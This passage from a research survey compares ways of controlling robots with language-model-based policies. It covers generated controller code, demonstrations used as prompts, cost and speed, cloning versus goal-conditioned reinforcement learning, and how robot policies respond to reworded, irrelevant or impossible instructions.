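A model can also write a program that controls the robot without waiting for the model. For a simulated piano, Astra wrote a controller that sends 45 joint commands every twentieth of a second, much too often to call the model each time.

Leet and colleagues summarise two laboratory studies of such code. In July 2026, Anthropic tested 12 models in simulation and found that direct control was less reliable than letting the models write code or train policies. Jia and colleagues later let Astra mix direct commands with Python programs on real robot arms. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

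*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compares the three arrangements with Astra, using a real two-arm robot and 20 fixed scenes per test. The figures come from a vendor, the data company Toloka. In the harder test, the robot had to pick out a named object from three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Astra succeeded in 90% of scenes when it chose each movement from images, at about $5 an attempt. A conventional control program that Astra had written succeeded in 30%.

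That program usually found the right object because it used a separate network to locate named things in pictures. It failed on shapes its code didn't allow for, such as clamps. On an easier test with one object and one container, the program scored 60%, while Astra scored only 25% when choosing from a list of prepared movements. In that setup Astra worked from text descriptions, so its low score may be due more to the missing images than to the list of movements, as Guo and colleagues' results suggest.

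### A demonstration in the prompt

Instructions in words leave out many details. The roboticist Chris Paxton gives the example of "put away the groceries", which doesn't specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face. He argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026) that a single demonstration on the same hardware would be a nearly perfect way to specify a task, because it shows what to do at every instant.

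He was writing in August 2026, days after two companies released robot models that take a demonstration as a prompt. Generalist's GEN-1.5 needs 3 to 12 seconds of someone doing the task with a pair of hand-held grippers, and Skild AI's S1 takes a video of a person doing it. According to 凤凰网's *硅谷今日最热具身模型！不用后训练，看一遍就学会* (2026), a Chinese press report, S1 succeeded on 66% of unseen tasks after one video, compared with 9% for a vision-language-action model given instructions in words. Matching S1 by fine-tuning would take about 380 demonstrations. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) had already trained a network to use recordings of a new task as context for its next actions.

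These models do train on robot or human movements beforehand. Li Yuan (2026) explains in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that a few seconds of video can't teach a robot how to grasp, but can indicate which of the robot's abilities the user wants. That sounds much like the selector account, with a video in place of the sentence.

Astra allows a test without such training. Liu and colleagues cut a recorded demonstration into short blocks, each containing actions and the images from before and after them. The prompt contains, in order, the instruction, these blocks, Astra's own recent actions in the same format, and the current view. Astra outputs the next few actions, and the software adds the outcome to the prompt. The network itself does not change.

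| Test of Astra | Trials per condition | Without demonstration (%) | With demonstration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 50 simulated tasks | 500 | 53.2 | 73.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues, five simulated tasks | 50 | 64.0 | 86.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, three tasks on a real arm (progress score) | 15 | 14.5 | 63.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues, two tasks on a real arm, human video | 6 | 0 | 67 |
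| Zhang and colleagues, 34 simulated tasks | 340 | 22.9 | 17.9 |

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026, *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*) showed Astra videos of a person picking up a towel or a notebook. The score Liu and colleagues reported rose to 78.9 with three demonstrations instead of one.

The drop in the last row is probably not due to chance, given the number of trials. When Zhang and colleagues described the demonstration in text instead of showing it, success fell further, to 12.9%. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions from a scene where the objects stood elsewhere. Their demonstrations gave the gripper's positions, whereas Guo, Zhou, Liu and their colleagues all recorded actions as relative movements. If someone moves the carrot, "lower the gripper 5 centimetres and close it" can still apply, whereas a fixed position would send the gripper to the wrong place.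 Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of the demonstration help. Each figure below comes from 50 trials, so small differences mean little.

| What the prompt contained besides the instruction | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 |
| First and last images | 46 |
| Images from the whole sequence | 64 |
| Written steps | 78 |
| Image sequence and recorded actions | 82 |
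| Image sequence, recorded actions and written steps | 86 |

A final image resembles the goal images that helped Octo, but here it showed a differently arranged scene and didn't help. Written steps did help, which suggests that demonstrations supply some information that a short instruction lacks but a longer one could include.

Other parts are harder to put into words. When asked to put a mug in a microwave, Astra kept reaching down from above, and the microwave door blocked the arm. After receiving the recorded actions, it changed its angle of approach and succeeded. The recording showed how this particular arm could achieve the outcome specified in the instruction.

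A demonstration also includes details the user doesn't care about. Liu and colleagues showed Astra how to fold a towel, and it scored 100 on that towel but 40 on a larger one, apparently because it followed the demonstrated motion too closely. A video of someone putting a carrot on a plate doesn't show whether the exact spot matters or whether any vegetable would do. A sentence can make this clear, so demonstrations and instructions in words work best together.

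### Speed, cost and precision

Speed is the clearest advantage of trained policies. In Guo and colleagues' measurements, the trained policy π0.5 computed for about a tenth of a second to produce 2.7 seconds of movement, while their own system, running on a general model called Seed-2.1-Pro, computed for 9.7 seconds to produce 2.1 seconds. Such a delay is tolerable when the object is a bowl sitting on a table, but not when it is passing on a conveyor belt or when the robot is trying to stay upright. The robotics company Galbot had Astra steer a simulated walking robot, and 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours (Galbot Team, 2026, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*). With Gemini 4 Argon, slow replies sometimes left a real robot's arm stretched out for so long that it overheated.

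In tests by Leet and colleagues, faster service cost more per subtask, such as getting one object into a safe. Astra on its fastest service completed a subtask every 1.1 minutes at $4.51 each, while Gemini 3.8 Flash completed one every 4.2 minutes at $0.38. By contrast, a trained policy costs a lot up front for demonstrations and fine-tuning, but little per movement afterwards. A general model therefore suits a one-off task, while a factory that repeats one movement all day has good reason to train a policy.

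Precision depends partly on how well the model judges distance. In three examples, Astra's depth estimates were off by an average of 2 to 4 centimetres. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in early tests Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. More precise control may be possible. With one demonstration and close-up images from the wrist camera, Liu and colleagues' system fully succeeded at putting a coin into a money box in 37 of 50 scenes, correcting its aim by millimetres.

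All of these figures could soon be out of date. The best score in Leet and colleagues' tests doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, although four months is a short period for judging a trend.

Galbot also tried combining the two kinds of system, with π0.5 proposing movements and Astra accepting them or substituting its own. On ten RoboDojo tasks, many of which needed two coordinated arms, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50 trials and Astra alone in 13. π0.5 supplied 86% of the movement steps. On ten simpler tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, the pair in 46 and π0.5 alone in 18. π0.5 had trained on the RoboDojo tasks but not on the simpler ones, so its proposals helped on the RoboDojo tasks, but Astra mostly had to correct them on the others.

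## Compared with goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

π0.5 and most of the other trained policies in this account learned by copying operators, whereas goal-conditioned reinforcement learning rewards an agent for reaching its goal. The difference can be smaller than it sounds. Under certain conditions, an agent that copies correctly labelled recordings also learns to reach goals, and its instruction then works much like a goal. Robots meet only some of those conditions.

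### When copying amounts to reaching goals

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, made the argument for agents that learn entirely from their own attempts. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, needs no demonstrations and no value function. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The policy takes the goal as an input, so one network can learn from attempts at many different goals.
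2. Hindsight relabelling turns every attempt into a successful example for whatever goal it reached, such as a carrot beside the sink.
3. Success means being at the goal when time runs out. Speed earns nothing, so a roundabout route is as good an example as a direct one.
4. Each recorded action is therefore correct for the goal that the attempt reached, and the policy can copy it. Any later moment can serve as the goal for any earlier one, so an attempt of 50 steps yields 1,225 examples.
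5. The agent makes more attempts with the new policy, relabels them and copies them again.

Copying recorded actions that led to the goal works if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose the agent has ten steps left and copies an action that once led from its current state to the goal in ten steps. It reaches the same next state as before, nine steps from the goal, and the recordings contain an action for that state too. The agent can continue this way until it reaches the goal.

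Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of this for deterministic environments, provided that the policy gathering the data has some chance of trying every action in every state. The policy that best copies the data is then also the best policy for reaching goals. If a trained policy's action probabilities are within ε of that policy's, its success rate over T steps is lower by less than εT. For an ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, the difference is less than 10 percentage points.

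Without those conditions, the guarantee is weaker:

J(π) ≥ J_copy(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

J(π) is the probability of reaching the goal, J_copy(π) is the cloning objective on relabelled attempts, and C doesn't depend on the new policy. α measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the policy that gathered the data. With 50 steps and α at 0.01, the subtracted term is 0.98, while J can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore weak unless the policy changes very slowly and keeps gathering new data as it changes.

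Developers who train agents to imitate operators' recorded actions rely on the first four steps but usually leave out the fifth. Operators choose sensible actions, which helps, but they don't try everything an arm could do, and objects can slip unpredictably.

### Good actions and lucky ones

The fourth step is unreliable because an action may have led to the goal by luck. Suppose an arm can grasp a carrot by the tip or by the middle. The tip grasp works half the time and makes up 80% of the recorded attempts. The middle grasp works 90% of the time and makes up the other 20%. The developer then keeps only the successful attempts, as RT-1's developers did.

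Out of 100 attempts, 40 are successful tip grasps and 18 are successful middle grasps. A policy that clones these 58 recordings will choose the tip about 69% of the time (40/58). It will succeed about 62% of the time, slightly more than the 58% in the original data. A policy that maximises reward will always choose the middle and succeed 90% of the time.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. They studied policies that take a desired total reward, called the return, as their input instead of a goal. With success in place of the return, it reads:

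π(a | s, success) = β(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the data contains action a in state s. Cloning successes makes good actions more common, but the operators' habits still affect the cloned policy. Recording more of the same data would leave the 69% unchanged. New attempts would help, which is why the fifth step matters. If the arm kept making new attempts with its latest policy and cloned only the successful ones, the tip's share would fall to about 55% after the second round and 1% after the tenth.

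Asking a policy for the best possible return can even lower the return it gets. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, one action reliably earns slightly less than 1, while the other occasionally earns exactly 1 and otherwise nothing. A policy asked for a return of 1 always chooses the second action, because only that action ever produced a return of 1.

Their guarantee for such policies holds only if the world is almost deterministic and the requested return occurs in the data. The user must also know which return to request. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance drops sharply when the user requests a return much higher than the best in the data. So asking a cloned policy for a higher return is not enough to make it outperform its demonstrators.

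Copying still has practical advantages. Return-conditioned cloning could beat reinforcement learning methods that learn from a fixed dataset when there were only 25 human demonstrations of a simulated task with a pen. Those methods improved with 5,000 demonstrations. Robot developers often have few recordings per task, so many understandably prefer cloning.

### Joining separate recordings

Another possible advantage of reinforcement learning is stitching, which means joining parts of separately recorded behaviours to reach a goal that no single recording reached. For example, if one operator moved a carrot from a drawer to the counter and another moved a carrot from the counter to a pot, stitching would join the two behaviours to move a carrot from the drawer to the pot.

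Many reinforcement learning algorithms can work this out with temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of one state using the estimated value of the next:

V(s, g) ← r + γV(s′, g)

The value function learns from the second recording that "carrot on the counter" is a promising state for the goal "carrot in the pot". The update then passes some of that value back to "carrot in the drawer", although that state comes from another recording. Ordinary cloning has no such step. It trains on states paired with later states from the same recording, so it never pairs the drawer with the pot.

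Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, argue that more data of the same kind can't fix this, because it would lack the same pairs of start and goal. They found that a standard set of mazes tested stitching poorly, since most of its test pairs already occurred together in the training data. On new mazes without this overlap, two cloning methods struggled. Ten times as much data barely improved one of them, and adding layers to its network didn't help either.

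Their remedy still uses cloning but changes some of the goals. If one recording's goal is close to a state in a second recording, the software may replace that goal with a later state from the second. In the kitchen example, the actions that took the carrot from drawer to counter would also become examples for the goal "carrot in the pot". This improved one cloning method on five of six mazes. The remedy requires a way to tell when two states are close. That is difficult with camera images, although comparing raw pixels worked surprisingly well in pictures of simple mazes.

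Temporal-difference learning doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then tested them on moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. The temporal-difference agent succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four. It often moved a box diagonally too early, which led to arrangements it had never encountered.

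In a different test, agents trained to move two boxes had to move three. Some did well using Monte Carlo learning, which estimates value from what happened later in the same attempt, instead of temporal-difference learning. Larger value networks improved stitching more than the choice between the two methods did. Ghugare and colleagues' result with larger networks may differ because their policies cloned fixed datasets, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents learned value functions and gathered 500 million steps of their own experience.

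π0.7's trouble with the air fryer looks like a failure of stitching, which the coach got around by giving the robot one intermediate goal at a time.

### Combining instructions without reward

*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to get some of this ability on a real robot arm without reinforcement learning. It adds a second matching task to the same group's earlier method, GRIF, which trains networks to match sentences with goal images. In the new task, the networks learn to produce similar lists of numbers for a state and a later state from the same recording. "Carrot on the counter" occurs in both kitchen recordings, so training links the drawer and the pot to the same intermediate state. The list for the distant goal then resembles the list for a nearer one, so the policy can start towards the distant goal. The policy still learns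 by behaviour cloning.

The team tested a WidowX arm on instructions whose individual steps resembled the training data but whose combinations were new.

| Success with instructions in words (%) | Temporal alignment | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Several similar steps, such as putting spoons on towels | 88.9 | 30.0 |
| Several different foods to put in one container | 83.3 | 43.3 |
| Steps that depend on earlier steps, such as taking an item out of a closed drawer | 60.0 | 33.3 |

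The success rates for single tasks are multiples of a tenth or a fifth, so they come from few trials, but the differences are large. GRIF, the same method without the matching over time, never completed an instruction in the last two groups. It may have been a weak comparison, though, because a simpler cloned policy did better on several of those tasks. On single-step instructions, the new method had no statistically significant advantage.

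The arm also did better than one trained with advantage-weighted regression, which counts as reinforcement learning but mostly copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. That policy often stopped after one step, for example putting the banana in the bowl but leaving the other food on the table. Myers and colleagues judged actions by a rough measure of progress towards the goal. They didn't pass value from one recording to another, which is the feature that should help reinforcement learning stitch recordings together, so this comparison doesn't test it.

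Temporal alignment had mixed results in simulated tests against stronger methods. It did best in two mazes where a humanoid had to stitch together short recordings, scoring 46.1% in the medium maze against 36.2% for the best reinforcement learning method. In a large maze for a four-legged robot, it scored 12.8% and the best such method scored 18.5%. On one cube task that didn't require stitching, it scored 9.2% against 99.3%. Supervised training can evidently produce some stitching, but it doesn't replace reward in general.

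### What reward adds to a cloned policy

Developers can also train a policy to clone demonstrations first and then train it with reward. SIMA 2 was trained this way in games. For robot arms, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of this method with cloning alone, using OpenVLA in simulation. One version cloned 16,000 demonstrations, the point at which adding more stopped helping. The other cloned only 140 and then practised, receiving a small reward for holding the correct object and a larger one for placing it correctly. The team tested both versions with changes to what the camera showed, what the instruction referred to, and how the arm had to move.

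| Success (%) | Cloning | Cloning, then reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Vision: new table | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Vision: strong image noise | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| Meaning: new wording | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| Meaning: new object | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Meaning: two new objects, one of them named | 29.7 | 57.8 |
| Execution: new starting pose for the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Execution: object moves during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 |

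The rewarded policy is better in every row, so a more informative comparison is how much of its ordinary success each policy kept. On a new table, both kept about nine tenths. When the object jumped to a new place during the attempt, the cloned policy kept 37% and the rewarded one 79%, because the rewarded policy had learned to try again after an error, while the cloned policy carried on despite it.

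The gains under "meaning" are harder to interpret. With two familiar objects on the table, the arm trained with reward grasped the right one in 82.3% of attempts, up from 79.7%, while its success at the whole task rose from 61.5% to 75.0%. With two new objects, correct grasps rose by 9 percentage points and success by 28. Reward therefore seems to have improved what the arm did after choosing an object more than the choice itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that practice taught the arm a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object.

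The cloned policy was also at a disadvantage because its demonstrations came from a motion-planning program and probably contained no recoveries from failure. How well a cloned policy recovers depends heavily on the demonstrations it copies. Lynch and Sermanet's policies, which were trained on play data instead, often retried after a failure.

Work from 2026 broadly accepts this division. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) builds on the finding that reward training adds little robustness to visual changes, and explores ways to add altered images during training. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to reduce the resources needed for practice, which it treats as the main drawback. The gains from reward training can also be small. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), reward training in one simulator raised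 success in that simulator from 70.8% to 73.7%. On a separate test with moving objects, which the reward training hadn't included, success rose only from 25.7% to 26.6%.

Training with rewards doesn't reliably fix a policy's use of language. When Chen and colleagues, who described instruction-action binding, applied an existing reward-training method to π0.5, the model stayed about as poor at new requests as before. Policies that had first learned from matched pairs of scenes mostly kept their advantage through the same reward training, so the variety of the data mattered more than the training objective in these experiments. According to *Z-1* (2026), developers also often freeze the vision-language part of the model during reinforcement learning to keep training stable, which limits how far practice can correct errors in connecting words to images.

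In these experiments, the instruction determines which result the software rewards, but the agents practise only a limited set of tasks. Fuller goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains on many goals, is still rare in vision-language-action models. *OGPO* (2026), from October, combines it with behaviour cloning on a fixed dataset to help robots recover from errors, and describes its method as the first framework of its kind.

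### Recap: a label for better actions

Physical Intelligence's Recap method combines the two approaches differently. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train a version of π0.6 to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A robot attempts a task, sometimes with a person taking over to correct it, and people then judge whether the attempt succeeded.

From these attempts and the earlier demonstrations, a second network learns a value function. It receives the camera images and the instruction, and estimates how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt costs a large extra amount. The software then works out an action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the value function expected:

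A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after those steps) − V(before them)

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps, so V is −100. Fifty steps later, it predicts 30 more. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot had fumbled the coffee and the second prediction had been 90 more steps, the advantage would have been −40.

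The software turns this number into text. The policy's input includes "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. A positive label means roughly that the action is better than average in that situation. Actions from a person's corrections are always labelled positive. The policy learns by cloning all the actions, good and bad, with their labels. When the robot is at work, the label is always set to positive.

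In the carrot example, if value is the chance of success, its average before the grasp is 0.58. A tip grasp lowers it to 0.5 and a middle grasp raises it to 0.9. Only the middle grasp gets a positive label, so a policy conditioned on that label always chooses it. Recap can therefore correct the mistake that produced the 69%, even though the policy still learns by cloning. This works only if the value function evaluates the grasp before chance determines the outcome. If the N steps include the carrot's rise or fall, successful tip grasps also get positive labels and the mistake recurs.

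The value function also combines evidence from different recordings of the same task. An action can get a positive label if it leads to a state from which other attempts usually succeeded, even if its own attempt later failed. But Amin and colleagues use Monte Carlo estimates, which measure how well past behaviour did from each state, not how well the best possible policy could do. They chose this method because it was simple and reliable, but acknowledge that it is less optimal than some alternatives.

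After learning from its own attempts on the robot with Recap, the model successfully completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and failed roughly half as often. In a stricter test, the robot had to leave a shirt with its collar facing upwards, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that a policy can improve on what it copied. Two other reinforcement learning methods did much worse on T-shirts and shorts with the same data, although the company implemented those methods itself.

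The method combines a value function and practice, both from reinforcement learning, with the written instructions and cloning used in language-conditioned imitation learning. Its label resembles π0.7's quality labels but rates each action instead of a whole recording. People still have to judge the attempts and reset the scene, and the robot explores little beyond what it already tends to do.

Amin and colleagues didn't test instructions that conflict with a familiar scene. A value function, like a policy, can learn to rely on vision and ignore the instruction. If the espresso machine already reveals the task, the network can estimate the remaining steps without using the instruction, and its labels then won't train the policy to use it either.

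### How close the comparison is

| Point of comparison | Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning | Cloning labelled recordings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reach the goal | Match the recorded actions | Equivalent only under strict conditions; chance and habit separate them |
| Notion of success | A reward tests the result during training | A person or program labels what a recording achieved, and training never checks the policy's own results | Similar use of labels, but only reward penalises the policy's own failures |
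| Recovery from disturbance | Any recovery that reaches the goal earns reward | The policy learns recoveries that the recordings contain | Varied recordings narrow the gap; practice with reward has the advantage |
| Stitching | Temporal-difference learning supports it but can fail on complex tasks | Rare without altered goals or matching over time | A real difference, but smaller than researchers once thought |
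| Improvement beyond the demonstrator | Practice can find better actions | Selecting successes helps a little, but the operators' habits remain | The clearest difference, which Recap reduces by adding reward |

A cloned policy takes an instruction as input in the same place that a goal-conditioned policy takes a goal. But training teaches it to imitate what operators did in recordings labelled with that instruction, even when other actions would have worked better. Recap's positive label shifts the policy towards actions that work, while the instruction still identifies the task.

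## Compared with prompting a language model

A chatbot can understand a request that is worded in many different ways and leaves most of the background unsaid. It can also combine skills, pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, ask what the user means, or refuse. If an instruction to a robot works like a prompt, the robot's trained policy should have at least some of these abilities.

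### Rewording and irrelevant remarks

In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to reword LIBERO's instructions, and experts discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. In a second test, the team kept the original instructions but added an irrelevant remark before or after each one.

The Goal tasks, which all share one scene, are the most informative. With the original wording, OpenVLA succeeded on 77.5% of them, a smaller model called UniAct on 67.5%, and π0 on 91.5%. The table shows how many percentage points each policy lost.

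| Change to the instruction | Example | OpenVLA | UniAct | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by a person | "move the bottle of wine to the top of the cabinet" | 19.3 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| One extra word | "moreover" | 9.9 | 5.0 | none |
| Short random remark | "nostalgia strikes after dinner" | 34.0 | 28.0 | 13.6 |
| Long random remark | A sentence about gloomy weather | 58.6 | 39.0 | 46.7 |
| Description of an object | "padlock are made of metal" | 47.1 | 37.0 | 22.7 |
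| Command no robot arm could carry out | "bite into the soft plum" | 49.5 | 39.2 | 31.9 |
| Location of another object | "the bowl is in the basket" | 52.0 | 51.5 | 35.9 |

Short remarks that resembled robot commands lowered performance more than random remarks did. π0 lost fewer points on the other three groups, where the scene mostly reveals the task. Remarks about locations, for example, lowered its score there by an average of 14 points.

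A chatbot asked to translate a sentence will normally do so even if the request includes a remark about the weather, but when a long remark came before the instruction to turn on the stove, π0 picked up a cup. Moskalenko and colleagues also measured how similar each kind of remark was to the real instructions in the internal representations of Llama 2, the language model in OpenVLA. Success tended to fall further as the similarity rose. This is only a correlation, but it fits the selector account, in which extra words could make a sentence resemble the label of a different behaviour. Using a language model to remove the irrelevant text first helped with random remarks, but much less with remarks that resembled commands.

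Rewording an instruction can also help a great deal. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) searched for instructions that made a policy succeed more often, without changing its network. They tried 16 variations on a sequence of short instructions, kept the best, and trained a small language model to produce such instructions from the camera images. The policy MolmoAct2's success rate at sorting cubes with a real arm rose from 40.0% to 76.7%, with 30 trials. π0.7's air fryer result reportedly improved even more after rewording.

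Better wording helps chatbots too, but their users can usually guess which wording is clearer. Jeong and colleagues found that instructions with similar meanings could produce drastically different behaviour, and that it was hard to predict which would work.

### Background knowledge after robot training

Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, turned quiz questions into robot tasks. Two pictures lie on a simulated table, and the robot answers by placing a cube on one of them. Each question appears twice, with the pictures' positions swapped, so a policy that always chooses the left picture scores 50%.

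The comparison below includes Prismatic-7B, the kind of vision-language model OpenVLA was built from, and Magma, which was trained on robot data and image-text data together.

| Correct answers (%) | Prismatic-7B, answering in text | OpenVLA | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 89 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 | 81 |
| Time | 96 | 49 | 77 |
| Living things | 82 | 52 | 77 |
| Traffic | 76 | 46 | 80 |
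| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 94 |

OpenVLA scored 89% on colours, so it could usually place the cube where it needed to go. Its 50% on celebrities is therefore good evidence that it could no longer use knowledge that its source model, Prismatic, had. The size of the loss is less certain because Prismatic answered in words and didn't have to move anything. The test can't establish that π0 lost any knowledge. Its source model, PaliGemma, scored at chance even on colours, on which π0 scored 86%, so the text test probably understated what PaliGemma had learned.

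Some of the knowledge may still be in the network without affecting the robot's movements. For four of the question categories, Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from each layer's internal state. The classifiers were most accurate in the middle layers and less accurate near the action output. In π0, the best accuracy was 65% in the language-model part and 55% in the action expert, compared with 75% and 73% in Magma.

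### What erodes the knowledge and what preserves it

Recordings of someone moving cans give a network no reason to keep recognising celebrities, so behaviour cloning can overwrite that ability.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found another cause in policies with a separate action expert, such as π0. The expert starts with random weights, so its early errors contain little useful information about how to interpret a sentence. Ordinary training still uses those errors to adjust the language model, through the attention links between the two. In one example, π0 grasped a piece of trash when instructed to put a spoon in a bin.

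Their remedy, which π0.7 also uses, blocks these adjustments by treating the language model's keys and values as fixed numbers when the expert trains. The whole system minimises

−Σ log p(next text or action token) + ‖predicted direction − correct direction‖²

The first term trains the language model to predict text and a tokenised version of the operator's movements. The second term trains only the action expert by flow matching.

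Blocking the adjustments improved instruction following, and adding image-text data helped most with objects missing from the robot recordings. Policies trained with the language model completely frozen to preserve its knowledge scored 0%, because the model had never learned the features that robot control needs.

RT-2's developers had already kept web data in the training mixture for this reason, but that doesn't always work. InternVLA-M1 also trained on web and robot data and scored 52% on celebrities in Kachaev and colleagues' test. Driess and colleagues say that even with the language model protected, their policies still sometimes ignore instructions, probably because scenes and tasks go together in the training data, so a policy can infer the task from the scene.

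### Commands from whole tasks to single movements

Robot policies often combine familiar skills more successfully when given the steps. Jeong and colleagues' instruction-writing model improved π0.5's performance on 13 new combinations of tasks without changing π0.5 itself. Fine-tuning π0.5 on successful attempts from the same source made it perform slightly worse on those combinations.

*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to accept much more detailed commands. These Steerable Policies can take a whole task ("put the carrot in the pot"), a subtask ("reach for the carrot") or a movement ("move left"). A command can also use coordinates in the camera image to give a path for the gripper or the position of an object, or it can mix several of these styles.

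The commands came from existing recordings, through a finer-grained form of hindsight relabelling. Software located the objects and tracked the gripper, and Google's Gemini described each short segment in the different styles. This turned 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands without any new robot movements.

To find out how much the policy could do with good commands, the team had a person watch the robot and change the command when necessary, at most once every two seconds. The robot then succeeded at nearly 100% of tasks, far more than with task-level commands alone. Coordinates worked best for unfamiliar objects that the policy couldn't identify by name, and movement commands worked best for tasks that depended on spatial relations. The policy evidently had many skills that it didn't use when given an ordinary instruction.

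Gemini 3.0, a general model, then replaced the person. Its prompt contained the task, the current image, earlier images and commands, and a short description of what each style is good for. After every 20 robot steps, it chose another command. In one trial, Gemini gave the coordinates of a banana, but the robot moved toward the wrong one. Gemini noted the failure and switched to "move right and down to the banana on the right". This is learning in context, because the earlier attempts in the prompt changed the next command while the network stayed the same.

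The main comparison was with a hierarchical system like SayCan, in which Gemini had the same history but could give only subtasks. The robot made more progress on every group of tasks, including the two long ones, when Gemini could use the full range of commands. With subtasks alone, Gemini could recognise that the robot had mistaken a mushroom for a hammer, but could only tell it to reach for the hammer again, and the robot repeated the mistake. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned a smaller model to reason about the scene and issue commands to a Steerable Policy. This combination outperformed ordinary versions of OpenVLA and π0.5, as well as three policies trained on similar reasoning data.

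In the Gemini experiment, only Gemini learned from the examples. The policy received only the latest command and image, so nothing from the failed attempt carried over to its next movement. Policies built to take a demonstration as a prompt, such as GEN-1.5, use examples more like a language model does.

### Requests that the robot can't carry out

A chatbot asked about an object missing from a photograph can point out that it isn't there. Most robot policies can only output movements, so they can signal a problem with an instruction only by staying still.

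*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an instruction names something absent. In the first version of the paper, an ordinary policy called LLARVA recognised none of these requests as false in any of nine simulated tasks, and produced movements as it would for any other instruction.

The team then trained a version of the model to answer in words, using a mix of ordinary demonstrations and false requests with suitable replies. If asked to close a safe when the scene contains only a jar, it should say it doesn't see a safe and ask whether the user means the jar. If asked to open an elephant, it should say there is no elephant and stop. The published version of *Do What?* reports that this training improved detection of false requests by 58.89% and successful responses to them by 27.89%. The first version of the paper reported much higher figures, 97.56% and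 50.78%. It also reported that success on ordinary requests stayed about the same, at 43% compared with 39% for LLARVA.

The training clearly helps, but the policy may have learned to object whenever an instruction differs from the scene's usual one, without checking for the object. This simpler rule could work well because each simulated scene is paired with one task. A policy that follows it might also object to a counterfactual instruction that it could carry out.

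The opposite risk is mistaking incompetence for refusal. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore pairs each faulty request with a feasible one from the same starting position. A policy gets credit for refusing only if it can do the feasible task and holds back on the faulty one. Navigation robots have a similar problem. *VLN-NF* (2026) reports that a robot sent to find a missing object may search indefinitely, but that just giving it a "not found" option can make it give up too early.

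*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) also includes requests that are already fulfilled, such as "put the carrot on the plate" when the carrot is on it. Such tests are relevant to whether agents pursue goals, as well as to whether they refuse requests.

### How far the likeness goes

Physical Intelligence presents robot control as an extension of prompting. Driess and colleagues note that people can prompt language models to do anything from writing poems to solving mathematics problems. They call adding physical actions a natural next step after adding images, which produced vision-language models. The company's π0.7 supports the comparison, since it worked better with extra labels in its prompt and more varied training tasks. On this view, today's robot policies are like early language models, and broader training data should make them easier to prompt.

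Robot data contains far fewer distinct tasks than text does. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, counted 577 distinct instructions in the public RT-1 data, using a vocabulary of 49 words. Alpaca, a fairly small dataset for teaching language models to follow instructions, has 52,996 distinct instructions. Fewer than 1% of commands in the robot datasets contain a negation, so a policy has little chance to learn what "don't touch the knife" means.

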